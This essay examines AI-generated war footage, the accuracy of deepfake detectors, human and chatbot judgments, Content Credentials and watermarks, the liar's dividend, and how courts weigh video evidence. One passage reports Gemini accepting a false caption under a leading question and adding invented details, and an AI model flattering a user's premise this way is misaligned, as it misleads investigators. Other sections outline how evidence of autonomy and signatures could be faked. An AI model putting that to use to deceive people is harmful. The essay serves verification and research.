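AI-generated war footage that experts identified as fake drew tens of millions of views in nearly two weeks, according to ABC 17 News. Cyabra, which sells services for detecting such campaigns, gives a higher figure, partly because it covers a whole campaign, including posts with no AI in them. In both cases, one person can account for several views, and a view does not show that the person believed the post. Some of the material is openly fake. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* explains that Iran mocked Trump with AI-made parodies meant to promote a point of view, not to fool anybody. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told reporters about the realistic fakes that "people believe it and they're amplifying it". He is probably right about many viewers, but measuring how many would take surveys.

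Investigators have been harder to fool. They quickly recognized the Bilyi Kolodiaz soldier as fake, and ISW did not accept the altered flag-raisings as evidence of Russian control. So far, synthetic media may have hindered them mainly by taking up their time. Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat said in a talk that the established methods still worked but that investigators increasingly came across AI material they could not verify, which led to time-consuming dead ends (summarized in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, Fiorella 2025). Even a team that never makes a mistake has to check about 11 clips to obtain ten real ones if one in ten is fake, and 20 if half are fake.

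This favourable record counts only exposed fakes, so it misses any clip that deceived everyone. The fakes from Ukraine may look crude because analysts recognised them by their crudeness, and ISW thinks the true total is higher than 35. Some of the suspected clips may also be real footage with compression faults, wrongly counted as fake.

Two independent teams could estimate how many fakes they had missed by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. If one team found 40 fakes, another found 30, and 20 were on both lists, the second team would have found half of the first team's fakes. If it also found half of all fakes, there would be 60 in total. The two teams together would have found 50 and missed ten. But this assumes that every fake is equally easy to find. Both teams would probably miss a very good fake, so the estimate of ten would be too low.

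Later events can help expose fakes about territory, because an army that has captured a town can usually show more evidence of it than a single flag. They less often correct fakes about attacks on civilians, particularly when outsiders cannot visit the site.

### Faking an autonomous weapon

None of the fakes described above purported to show a weapon choosing its own target. The closest parallel is a drone killing that Ukrainian military intelligence staged in December 2025. The agency faked the death of Denis Kapustin, commander of the Russian Volunteer Corps, which fights for Ukraine. The supposed weapon was an FPV drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The agency later released footage of the staging and said the operation had protected Kapustin, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Releases Video of Russian Volunteer Corps Commander*. An armed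 force can therefore fake a drone attack with real equipment and no generated video. Faking an autonomous attack would take little more, because most evidence of autonomy is easy to imitate.

A statement from an official or manufacturer takes no effort to produce. In a few minutes, an editor could add a box around a fuel tank and the words "target found" to genuine footage from a drone's camera, and the clip would still pass geolocation. Even a real box would be weak evidence that the drone chose the target itself, since terminal guidance software can draw one around an object that a pilot has chosen. A skilled pilot can also make a drone appear to search and then swerve towards a target, without any editing.

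Wreckage costs somewhat more to fake. A forger could buy an Nvidia Jetson module for a few hundred dollars, scorch it and photograph it among real debris, and Nvidia could truthfully confirm the model from the photograph. Removing an antenna to suggest autonomy is easier still. A claim of radio silence depends on a log, which outsiders can check only if someone else was monitoring the same frequencies. A force that wanted to hide autonomy could leave a radio and antenna in the debris.

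Working software is much harder to fake. A forger could copy a list of target types onto a module in minutes, but a laboratory would expect the program to recognise those targets in new images and steer a drone towards them, so the forger would have to build much of an autonomous weapon. Planting matching copies in several drones recovered by different units would also require more people, any of whom might reveal the forgery.

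## Can detectors, trained eyes or signed files separate real from generated?

Most investigations begin with a video clip but no wreckage to examine. An investigator can run the clip through a detector, look for visible flaws, or check whether the camera signed the file. Detectors and human viewers make too many mistakes on forwarded war footage to settle a case by themselves. A valid signature is better evidence, but many phones don't add one, and sharing the file usually removes it.

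### How detectors learn

To train a detector, developers collect thousands of real and generated files, label them, and adjust a neural network until it gives the generated ones higher scores. The network picks up whatever separates the two collections, which may be a trace of generation or an accident of how the files were collected. One such trace is the faint regular patterns that appear when a generator enlarges a small internal image to full size. But if every real clip runs at 30 frames a second and every generated one at 24, a detector can score almost perfectly by measuring the frame rate. Liu, Luan and colleagues warn in *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) that mismatches like this have inflated scores on earlier tests.

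A new generator leaves different traces, so a detector trained on older generators may miss its output. Platforms also compress files to save space, which discards the fine detail where many of the traces are.

Liu and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake and some showing war, and simulated reposting them repeatedly on six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X. The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real clip. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

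| Detector | What it examines | Earlier test set | New fakes, before reposting | New fakes, after repeated reposting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine pixel patterns | 0.98 | 0.93 | About 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | The content of the scene | 0.74 | 0.63 | About 0.57 |
| D3 | Changes from frame to frame | About 0.69 | About 0.69 | About 0.69 |

The detector WaveRep worked well on clips from new generators, but its performance fell close to chance within five reposts. D3's performance held up after reposting but was never good. When the researchers allowed each of 18 detectors to wrongly flag only 1% of real clips, WaveRep did best, catching 14% of the fakes.

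War footage causes further problems for detectors. Phone cameras refocus repeatedly, distort fast objects and produce grainy pictures in the dark, and D3 wrongly flagged real clips with such faults 39 percentage points more often than other real clips. Detectors that assess the content of a scene had the opposite problem of missing fakes. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught only about a third as many fakes when the clips showed war, crime, disasters or security-camera footage. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic movement of such scenes, which real recordings also have.

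Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, reached similar results using fakes that began in real places, which matters for geolocation. They took the first frames of 1,830 real crisis videos and had nine generators continue the scenes. Seven conventional detectors that had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public tests averaged only 0.44 to 0.57 on these clips. Simulated reposting cut the share of fakes caught by another group, AI models specially trained to recognise generated video, from 46% to 1.4%.

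As contrary evidence, *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports a detector whose average AUC stayed above 0.92 under fairly strong video compression. But that test compressed each video once, whereas a clip from a war may be compressed repeatedly as it passes through several apps. The detector is worth testing on forwarded clips before anyone relies on it for them.

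### Fakes that people really shared

Tests on material that has circulated online are more useful than tests that simulate reposting, which is only an approximation. One early test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used fakes from social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

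*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested newer tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, mostly American. The best of 15 academic and government detectors had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Commercial tools did better on images, where Reality Defender was right 93.5% of the time. On video, the three commercial tools tested were right 45% to 77% of the time. Calling every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, because most of the videos were fake.

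Firms that sell detectors sound more confident, and Columbia Journalism Review notes that their websites can easily leave readers optimistic. Lin and colleagues found several companies claiming accuracy above 98% or 99%, but four of the nine commercial image tools they tested scored below 65%. One vendor's paper, *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), reports 95.9% accuracy on still images that had circulated on Reddit. That result is strong for shared images, but it comes from the seller and does not cover video.

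Partly altered pictures, such as a photograph of a real street with a missile added, are harder for detectors to catch. In the tests for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), detectors recognised real images better than fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photographs. Most also judged an altered picture of an arrested woman, which the White House had posted, to be real.

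Detectors also wrongly flag real war photographs as AI-generated. In April and May 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war through five detectors. The detectors got 10 of the 75 checks wrong (13%). One tool, ScamAI, made six of those ten mistakes, so the results depended heavily on the choice of tool. Fifteen photographs are too few for a precise error rate, but when most footage is real, even a rate well below 13% means wrongly flagging a lot of authentic footage.

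### Why half the flagged clips may be real

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of real clips. If 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, it will flag 90 fakes and 90 real clips, so half of its flags will be wrong. If 500 are fake, it will flag 450 fakes and 50 real clips, and 90% of its flags will be correct. An accuracy figure therefore means little to an investigator who does not know roughly how common fakes are in the material.

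A negative result is more informative here. Only 10 of the 820 unflagged clips are fake, or about 1.2%, compared with 10% before the test. But this depends on the detector catching 90% of fakes, and none of the 18 detectors that Liu and colleagues tested could do that without flagging a great many real clips. At WaveRep's stricter setting, the investigator would flag 14 fakes and nine real clips, and miss 86 fakes.

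A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that both react to heavy compression will tend to flag the same real clips. Rerunning a test is also safer than trusting a screenshot of one. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reproduces a picture that purported to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph taken in Iran.

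### Satellite images

Researchers have tested detectors less on satellite images than on faces and video, and the high scores come mostly from easy conditions. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two kinds of neural network on more than 130,000 images. The better one was right 95.11% of the time and the other 87.02%. All the fakes were fully generated images from older generators, and the test images came from the same two datasets as the training images.

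Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, show that such scores may not carry over to other datasets. They trained a detector called AIDE on the larger of those two datasets. It scored a perfect 1.00 on that dataset but 0.54 on their own, where guessing would score 0.5. Their dataset has 18,410 images, with real pictures from six collections and fully generated ones from eight generators. After training on it, AIDE was right 99% of the time on images from familiar sources, 89% with new generators, and 81% when the real images also came from new collections. Detectors had particular trouble with real pictures that showed cloud, low contrast or empty land, all of which are common in satellite imagery of war zones.

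For strikes, the more important forgery is a local edit, such as a crater added to a real base. Arndt and colleagues' dataset includes 2,410 locally edited images. For some, they moved or pasted in part of a real image, and for others, an AI model filled in a chosen area. They tested how well programs could mark the altered pixels, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a program misses altered pixels or marks unaltered ones. TruFor scored 0.62 as released and 0.80 after training on this dataset. When the researchers trained it on another satellite dataset instead, it scored 0.95 on that dataset but only 0.27 on their own.

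TruFor also did badly in the reverse test, scoring 0.41 on the other dataset after training on the images from Arndt and colleagues. Different AI tools had made the edits in the two datasets. TruFor can therefore find many local edits of the kinds it has trained on, but it does much worse on unfamiliar ones. An image of the same place from a second satellite company remains better evidence.

### What people can see

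Visible mistakes still expose careless fakes. PolitiFact points to pictures, supposedly of captured American soldiers, that still had the Gemini logo in a corner, and to clips no longer than eight seconds, the limit of some video generators. A missing logo or a longer clip is not evidence that footage is real, since anyone can crop a picture or join clips.

Four recent studies asked people to judge videos. Two of them, by Liu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, used the kinds of clip described above. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) used historical, film and nature scenes, and *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of people speaking to a camera or an audience.

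| Study | Fakes that people recognised | Real clips that people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 45% | 67% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% made from text, 79% animated from a picture | 64% |
| Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 76% |
| Liang and colleagues | 69% from open-source generators, 53% from closed ones | Not given |

In the first three studies, people wrongly doubted between 24% and 36% of the real footage. Expertise in AI did not help in the test by Liu and colleagues. The 13 specialists were right 52% of the time and the 212 undergraduates 55%, though everyone judged the same 22 clips. Reviewers in the study by Liang and colleagues recognised only 41% of the fakes made with the generator Seedance 2.0.

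Training can help with still images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment with 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute online session with an expert, and then judged 40 different pictures. Half of the analysts saw one set first and half saw the other, so both trained and untrained analysts judged each picture. This prevented a difference in difficulty between the sets from being mistaken for an effect of training.

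Overall accuracy rose from 72% to about 82%. The estimated gain was 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of it came from real pictures, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points from 67%, though with a wide interval of 0.7 to 27.7. On AI-generated pictures, accuracy rose by about 4 points from 78%, a gain that chance could explain.

The analysts thus became less likely to call real pictures fake. Earlier training with pictures of faces had often made people better at spotting fakes but more suspicious of real photographs. One possible reason for the difference is that the expert included real pictures with compression and focus faults, to show that such faults do not prove AI was involved. Among the 1,000 clips in the earlier example, an analyst with these average scores would wrongly flag about 170 real clips after training, instead of about 300. That would save a newsroom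 a lot of wasted work and spare some witnesses a false accusation.

The result may not apply well to war video. All the pictures were stills of people, dating from 2024 or earlier, the clearest gain was for portraits, and the analysts took the second test immediately after the training. Still, trained people may be a better first check than free software. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) found that professional investigators judged images more accurately than any of six public tools.

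### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can fluently explain why footage looks real even when it is fake. Lin and colleagues gave the political videos to several general-purpose AI models in 2025. GPT-5 ranked them better than any academic detector, with an AUC of 0.85, but when it had to label each video, it called 37% of the fakes real. Judging by the overall figures, it labelled nearly all the real videos correctly, so its "fake" labels were much more reliable than its "real" ones. Some of these models can also search the web, and outside fact-checkers had already assessed the videos, so a model might have found the answer instead of working it out. It could not do that with a clip posted ten minutes ago.

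Newer models may do better, but the crisis videos that Liang and colleagues tested in 2026 were still difficult. They built one test around 633 generated clips that all five human reviewers had taken for real. Gemini's accuracy on it, averaged over real and fake clips, was about 55%. That figure describes the hardest cases rather than typical ones, because the researchers chose fakes that had fooled people.

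The wording of the question also matters. WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified it correctly when they asked a neutral question. When they said they had read that it was from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini's answer placed it in Los Angeles and added invented details. In another test, they put the label "10 October 2025, Gaza" on an older picture of an explosion. None of the answers they got from models the next day cast doubt on the date, although a ceasefire had reportedly been agreed. Later tests gave better answers, so a second investigator may be unable to reproduce the first one's result.

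An investigator who uses a chatbot should therefore ask a neutral question and leave out the caption. The useful parts of the answer are those a person can check, such as a link to an older copy of the clip.

### How Content Credentials work

Signed records concern where a file came from, not whether it looks fake, a distinction that Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) draw in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*. Under the C2PA standard, the process has four steps:

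1. The camera holds a secret key, and a certificate from a recognised issuer vouches for the matching public key.
2. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash of it. It writes the hash into a record, usually with the time and device type and sometimes the location, and signs the record with the secret key.
3. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that lists the changes and refers to the earlier one.
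4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks that the signature belongs to a certificate from an issuer it trusts.

If anyone alters the picture afterwards without adding a record, the hash no longer matches. Forging a signature without the key is not feasible. A valid record from a camera is therefore much stronger evidence than ordinary metadata.

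The record is easy to lose, however. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), screenshots, re-encoding by social platforms and deliberate removal all break the link between a file and its record. As with metadata, an investigator who finds a clip on Telegram will usually have to ask the witness for the original.

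A forger can also get a real signature. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva include in their list of threats an attacker who obtains a signing key for less than $50,000, which any army could afford. Sometimes the forger doesn't need the key. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken if he combined it with another exposure inside the camera. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. Revocation stops people from trusting later forgeries, but it also casts doubt on genuine pictures that carry the same certificates.

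Even if a camera's signing key is perfectly secure, someone can use the camera to film generated footage on a screen. The recording will have a valid signature and the camera's usual sensor noise pattern. Depth measurements or several seconds of movement around the scene would make this harder.

### Watermarks in generated files

Companies that make generators can watermark their output with a hidden signal that their own software can find later. In one method, Tree-Ring, the generator starts from random noise that contains a ring-shaped pattern. To check a picture, the software runs the generation process backwards and looks for the ring in the recovered noise. Because the signal is in the picture rather than in an attached record, it can survive changes that would remove Content Credentials.

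Google added checks for its watermark, SynthID, to Gemini, Chrome and Google Search in late 2025 and 2026. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, points out that SynthID works only on material made with Google's tools. The EBU also saw a check miss a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen.

The absence of a watermark does not prove that a file is real. The forger may have used another company's generator, used an open one with watermarking switched off, or removed the watermark. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva report that published attacks have reduced detection rates for three leading kinds of watermark to below 50%.

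A watermark is good evidence that an AI tool processed the file, but not that the event was invented. Someone may have used the tool to sharpen a real photograph, as apparently happened with a photo of the wreckage at the Kyiv film studio.

### Who can sign, and at what risk

Adoption of file signing was uneven in late 2026. Some professional cameras could sign pictures, including models from Sony. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* describes Sony's system. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs photographs from its camera app by default. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark generated output in a machine-readable form, which should make more of the fakes made by honest users identifiable. But bystanders film with whatever phone they have, and the checks investigators described for the Minab missile clip relied on buildings, shadows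 and signs of editing, not on a signature.

Signing can also expose a witness. The standard does not require a name, but a time and an exact location may be enough to identify someone who was filming alone on a roof. If a phone uses the same certificate for every picture, anyone who obtains two of its pictures can tell that they came from one device. Police who seize the phone may then be able to link it to footage posted anonymously. Google reduces this risk by using a new key and certificate for each photograph. Leaving out the location also helps, but it removes information an investigator would want.

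Secure capture apps instead handle the problem by separating what the public sees from what an investigator can check. The International Bar Association launched one, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. It records the time, location, and nearby phone masts and wireless networks, calculates a hash, and encrypts the footage on the phone. The user can then send everything to a protected archive without giving a name. Staff there keep the original and a record of who has handled it. ProofMode, from the Guardian Project and WITNESS, leaves the evidence with the user, who can post the clip publicly and give the signed data only to someone they trust. Tella encrypts files and can disguise itself with an innocent-looking icon.

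Network data makes filming a screen less useful to forgers, because a forger in another city would also have to fake the signals from phone masts and wireless networks around the supposed scene. But a witness must install the app before the attack, and having it on a phone at a checkpoint may be dangerous. Witnesses also can't upload footage to an archive abroad during an internet blackout like Iran's. These apps are therefore more suitable for local monitors who expect to document attacks than for a parent who starts filming when a school is hit.

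### Should signed capture be standard?

If every phone had signing built in, witnesses would not have to prepare. Investigators could check a file in seconds, and anyone denying the footage would have to explain away a valid signature as well as the picture. Detectors will probably not improve enough to make signing unnecessary. Liu and colleagues point out that a generator leaves nothing to detect if its output matches real video closely enough, whereas a signature does not depend on how good fakes become.

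The objection to signing is that people would start to distrust unsigned footage. Similarly, WITNESS staff think AI analysis may raise the standard of proof and favour well-equipped investigators over the communities closest to the harm. Distrust of unsigned footage would become more reasonable as more people adopted signing. In a made-up case where 2% of honest clips and no fakes are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery, since 98% of honest clips lack one too. If 90% of honest clips and 10% of fakes were signed, a fake would be nine times as likely as an honest clip to be unsigned.

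An editor should judge a missing signature by how often genuine clips from the same place and channel are signed. Even if 90% of genuine clips from Berlin arrived signed, the figure might be 3% for clips sent through Telegram from old phones in a besieged town. A missing signature on a clip from that town would be very weak evidence that it was fake, and an editor who applied the Berlin figure would throw out genuine footage.

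On balance, signing should be available on every phone, with a new key for each recording and no location data unless the user chooses to include it. Platforms should keep the signing record when the user agrees. Newsrooms and investigators can then count a valid signature in a clip's favour and test unsigned clips as they do now, by matching them to places, damage and footage from other cameras. It will be hard to keep treating unsigned clips this way once most of the footage they receive from rich countries is signed.

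## Can those responsible dismiss real evidence as fake?

Few clips from a war zone carry a digital signature, so anyone who dislikes what a clip shows can say that AI made it. In 2019, the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that such false claims would become more believable as the public learned about realistic fakes, an effect they named the "liar's dividend".

The theory depends on three premises, though the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, calls it simple. People have to know that convincing fakes exist, which most now do. That knowledge has to make them more willing to believe a false claim that real footage is fake. The claim also has to work better than other lies the liar could have told, such as "it wasn't us", because otherwise AI has added nothing. In court, the claim can help the liar even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt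 and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) points out that it may delay the trial or force the other side to pay for experts.

### Experiments with politicians

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, conducted between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of the remark and others read about it. Most then saw an invented response from the politician, and all rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to that person.

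The table shows how much support the politician gained by calling the story fake, compared with staying silent. Gains are in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' ratings varied.

| What the politician said | Scandal in text, 2021–22 | Scandal on video, February 2021 | Scandal on video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true these days | 0.17 | No clear gain | No clear gain |
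| My opponents are behind this | 0.21 | No clear gain | 0.14 |

Calling the story fake helped the politician substantially when people read about the scandal. In the first experiment, 32% to 34% of those who read such a claim opposed the politician, compared with 44% of those who saw no response. But the claim helped in only one of the four video tests. It may have worked there because more people knew about deepfakes by then: the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two video experiments. Another possible reason is that the later experiment took place just after an election, when people may have been readier to rally behind their party.

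The wording of the politicians' denials may also partly explain the difference between text and video. Those responding to text said the story was false, while those responding to video made the bolder claim that somebody had created a deepfake.

In one text-only experiment, calling the story fake beat apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that chance could explain. This result fits the theory least well, because it suggests that the politicians gained mainly from denying the story, whether or not they mentioned fakes. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may work better now that people expect misinformation, but their experiment could not test this.

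### Experiments since video generators improved

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians clearly benefited from calling a real video fake. In early 2024, they studied a German sample of 182 people, most of them students. Each watched a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the first politician scored 4.4 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. The second scored 4.1 and 3.0.

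However, an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent or simply denied it. Much of the gap may therefore come from the harm done by confessing. In the researchers' own analysis, only about a sixth of it (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. Even viewers who read the first politician's apology answered "undecided" on average when asked whether someone had manipulated the clip.

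In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a warning that seemed to come from a neutral source. In April 2023, participants watched an actor playing a local official admit to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 35 of 39 judged him guilty because of the video. Among those shown a notice wrongly calling the real clip a known deepfake, 25 of 38 did. The test was repeated in September 2024 with an actor playing a vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. The numbers were 50 of 60 without the notice and 45 of 57 with it, and the difference in average guilt ratings could have been due to chance. The second notice also persuaded hardly anyone that the clip was fake.

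In the bribery experiment, some participants saw only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder lowered their ratings of the man's guilt, even though it did not make them more likely to call the clip fake. This supports the idea that awareness of fakes weakens real evidence, but each group had at most 48 people. In some of the experiments covered by *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, seeing deepfakes made people trust news less, which supports the same idea.

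None of these denial experiments collected data after September 2024, so they do not show how people respond now that generated video is much better. Sarfraz and colleagues, whose clips included some from Google's Veo 3, reported that viewers tended to assume footage was synthetic. Their averages do not clearly support this, since half the clips were synthetic and viewers judged slightly under half of the clips to be synthetic. None of the denial experiments involved an army accused of killing people, and viewers may feel much more strongly about a country at war than about an unfamiliar politician.

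### The graves in Minab and the blanket in Gaza

Days after the strike on the Minab school, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

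The people who called the photograph fake had not fired the missile. The officials with the most reason to avoid blame used older methods: President Trump blamed Iran, and the Pentagon did not publish its inquiry. Neither had to call an image AI-generated. Still, a stranger's false claim that evidence is fake can help the attacker, and the attacker loses no credibility when someone disproves it.

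Rigot and Alimardani also describe Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza who had been displaced by the war and was raising money online to feed his family. Users on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. Image generators often garble writing, but so do makers of cheap textiles, who use English words as decoration. Ismail spent hours arguing that he was a real person. His case shows that the advice to look for visible flaws can produce false accusations, much as detectors produce false alarms. It also shows that these accusations can harm people who depend on strangers believing them, as Ismail did to get food.

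### Three rumours in Sudan

Accusations of AI use have caused trouble in Sudan even though AI-generated material is fairly rare there. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, compared the most-liked replies to two posts on X. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss attacking civilians. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, dismissed a real leaked recording of himself as AI-generated.

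| | Post sharing the fake Burhan recording | Ardol's post calling a real recording fake |
|---|---|---|
| Comments analysed | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Share of the reasons for distrust that concerned AI | 10.3% | 35.2% |

Ardol's claim convinced almost none of the commenters. Many thought the recording too intricate for AI at the time, and one pointed to overlapping voices and a navigation device in the background. Others thought Ardol untrustworthy. Commenters also rightly distrusted the Burhan post, but mostly because they distrusted the presenter or disputed his account of the war. Some accepted the fake recording and defended what Burhan seemed to say in it. These comments are the most-liked replies under two posts, which are a poor sample of the Sudanese public, and the label "distrusted" covers doubts about the caption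 as well as the recording.

A rumour about Hemedti (Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo), the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, was far more successful. Early in the war, supporters of the army said that Hemedti was dead and that any footage of him alive was AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports. Of 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of Hemedti, 52.6% thought the video was real, and the other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed attributes the rumour's success partly to wishful thinking, since some people saw Hemedti's death as deserved punishment and others hoped it would end the war.

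### Is the doubt new?

shirin anlen of WITNESS uses the term "ambient uncertainty" for the doubt that AI creates in wartime. Rigot and Alimardani apply it to "everything" and argue that it gives every party a licence to dismiss documented evidence. They report that in June 2025 some Iranians thought the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll from Israeli and American strikes, until they saw the consequences themselves. But the explanation they give is decades of official lying, which could have produced the same disbelief without AI.

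Officials were calling real evidence fake before they could plausibly blame a video generator. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister said there were fake photographs of police violence in Catalonia. The same year, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report, saying "You can forge anything these days", as Schiff and colleagues recount. Cameroon's government called a genuine execution video fake, and Russia said Ukraine had staged the bodies in Bucha. These examples cannot show whether denials have become more common. Finding out would take a count of official responses to verified footage over many years.

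AI has probably made denials harder to check. If someone said that a photograph was old or came from another country, a reporter could look up the claim. Cameroon's government said that the execution had happened elsewhere, and the ridgeline proved it wrong. The claim that AI made a picture names no other place or earlier copy, so the reporter has to prove that the picture is real instead of disproving a particular story about it. Anyone can also make the accusation within minutes of a post.

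The claim about "everything" is too strong, however. Ardol's critics readily believed a real recording, while many people doubted footage of a commander they wanted dead, so the doubt seems to be selective. Selective doubt still harms accountability, because an army is usually influenced most by its own country's public, whose members often have strong reasons to want the accusation to be false.

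### The Berkeley Protocol

A court can require someone who calls a video fake to explain why. It will also ask how the investigator got the video. The Berkeley Protocol, the UN manual mentioned at the start, binds no court, but it describes the records that a careful investigator should be able to produce. For each item, the investigator should save:

- the web address and the page's underlying code;
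- an image of the whole page, with the comments and other context;
- the video or picture itself, with any metadata;
- the collector's name, the time of collection and a hash of the file.

The investigator then stores one copy untouched, works on another, and logs everyone who handles either copy. Verification has to cover the source, the file and the content. A clip that passes the geolocation test may still come from an account that has posted fakes before, so the Protocol treats the source as a separate question.

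These requirements are demanding for a volunteer who saves clips from a Telegram channel at night. But most take little work if the investigator meets them when collecting the clips, and some are impossible to meet after the channel disappears.

### How the International Criminal Court weighs a video

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no special test for digital files. Under article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, judges may consider how much an item helps to prove and whether using it would be unfair. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen explain in *New evidence, new challenges* (2026) that the court lets the parties submit evidence during the trial and considers admissibility only at the end. Investigators may therefore wait years to learn how the judges assessed a clip, and the judges may write little about it in their judgment.

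In the 2024 judgment in Al Hassan, a case from Mali, the judges put considerable emphasis on independent corroboration when they assessed journalists' videos. In a 2025 judgment in a case from the Central African Republic, judges refused to attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent them. Prosecutors might face the same problem if they wanted to use posts from an army's official channel against a particular officer.

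The best-known ICC case built on social media footage never reached trial. In August 2017 the court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relying heavily on online videos that appeared to show him taking part in executions. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, far less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict. Al-Werfalli died before he appeared in court, so no defence lawyer challenged the videos. The case shows that ICC judges will issue a warrant based on such footage, but not whether the footage would withstand a challenge at trial.

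McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 ICC judges, one of them recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The judges did not see AI as a major threat to the use of footage from ordinary people, though they wanted more training. Their confidence is reasonable because the court gives corroboration a lot of weight. But the interviews ended before the altered war footage of 2026 appeared, and few of the court's trials had relied extensively on footage from ordinary people.

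### Must an objector name a defect?

Dashti, a legal scholar in Tehran, proposes a procedure for such claims. The party that offers a video first shows where it came from and how it was preserved. A party that suspects AI must then give a reason specific to that video, such as inconsistent metadata, an unexplained edit or a detector alert about a particular face. Saying that "videos can be deepfaked" would not be enough. If the reason is good enough, the judges order proportionate further checks. They might request the collection notes, appoint an expert, give the video less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

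The main legal objection is that an accused person does not have to prove anything. Article 66 places the burden of proof on the prosecutor, and article 67 forbids any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti answers that the accused would have to explain the doubt, not prove it. The court already requires notice of an alibi, which does not oblige the accused to prove innocence. The answer is persuasive as long as a lawyer with no budget for experts can meet the requirement. The prosecution would also have to give a reason before challenging the defence's footage.

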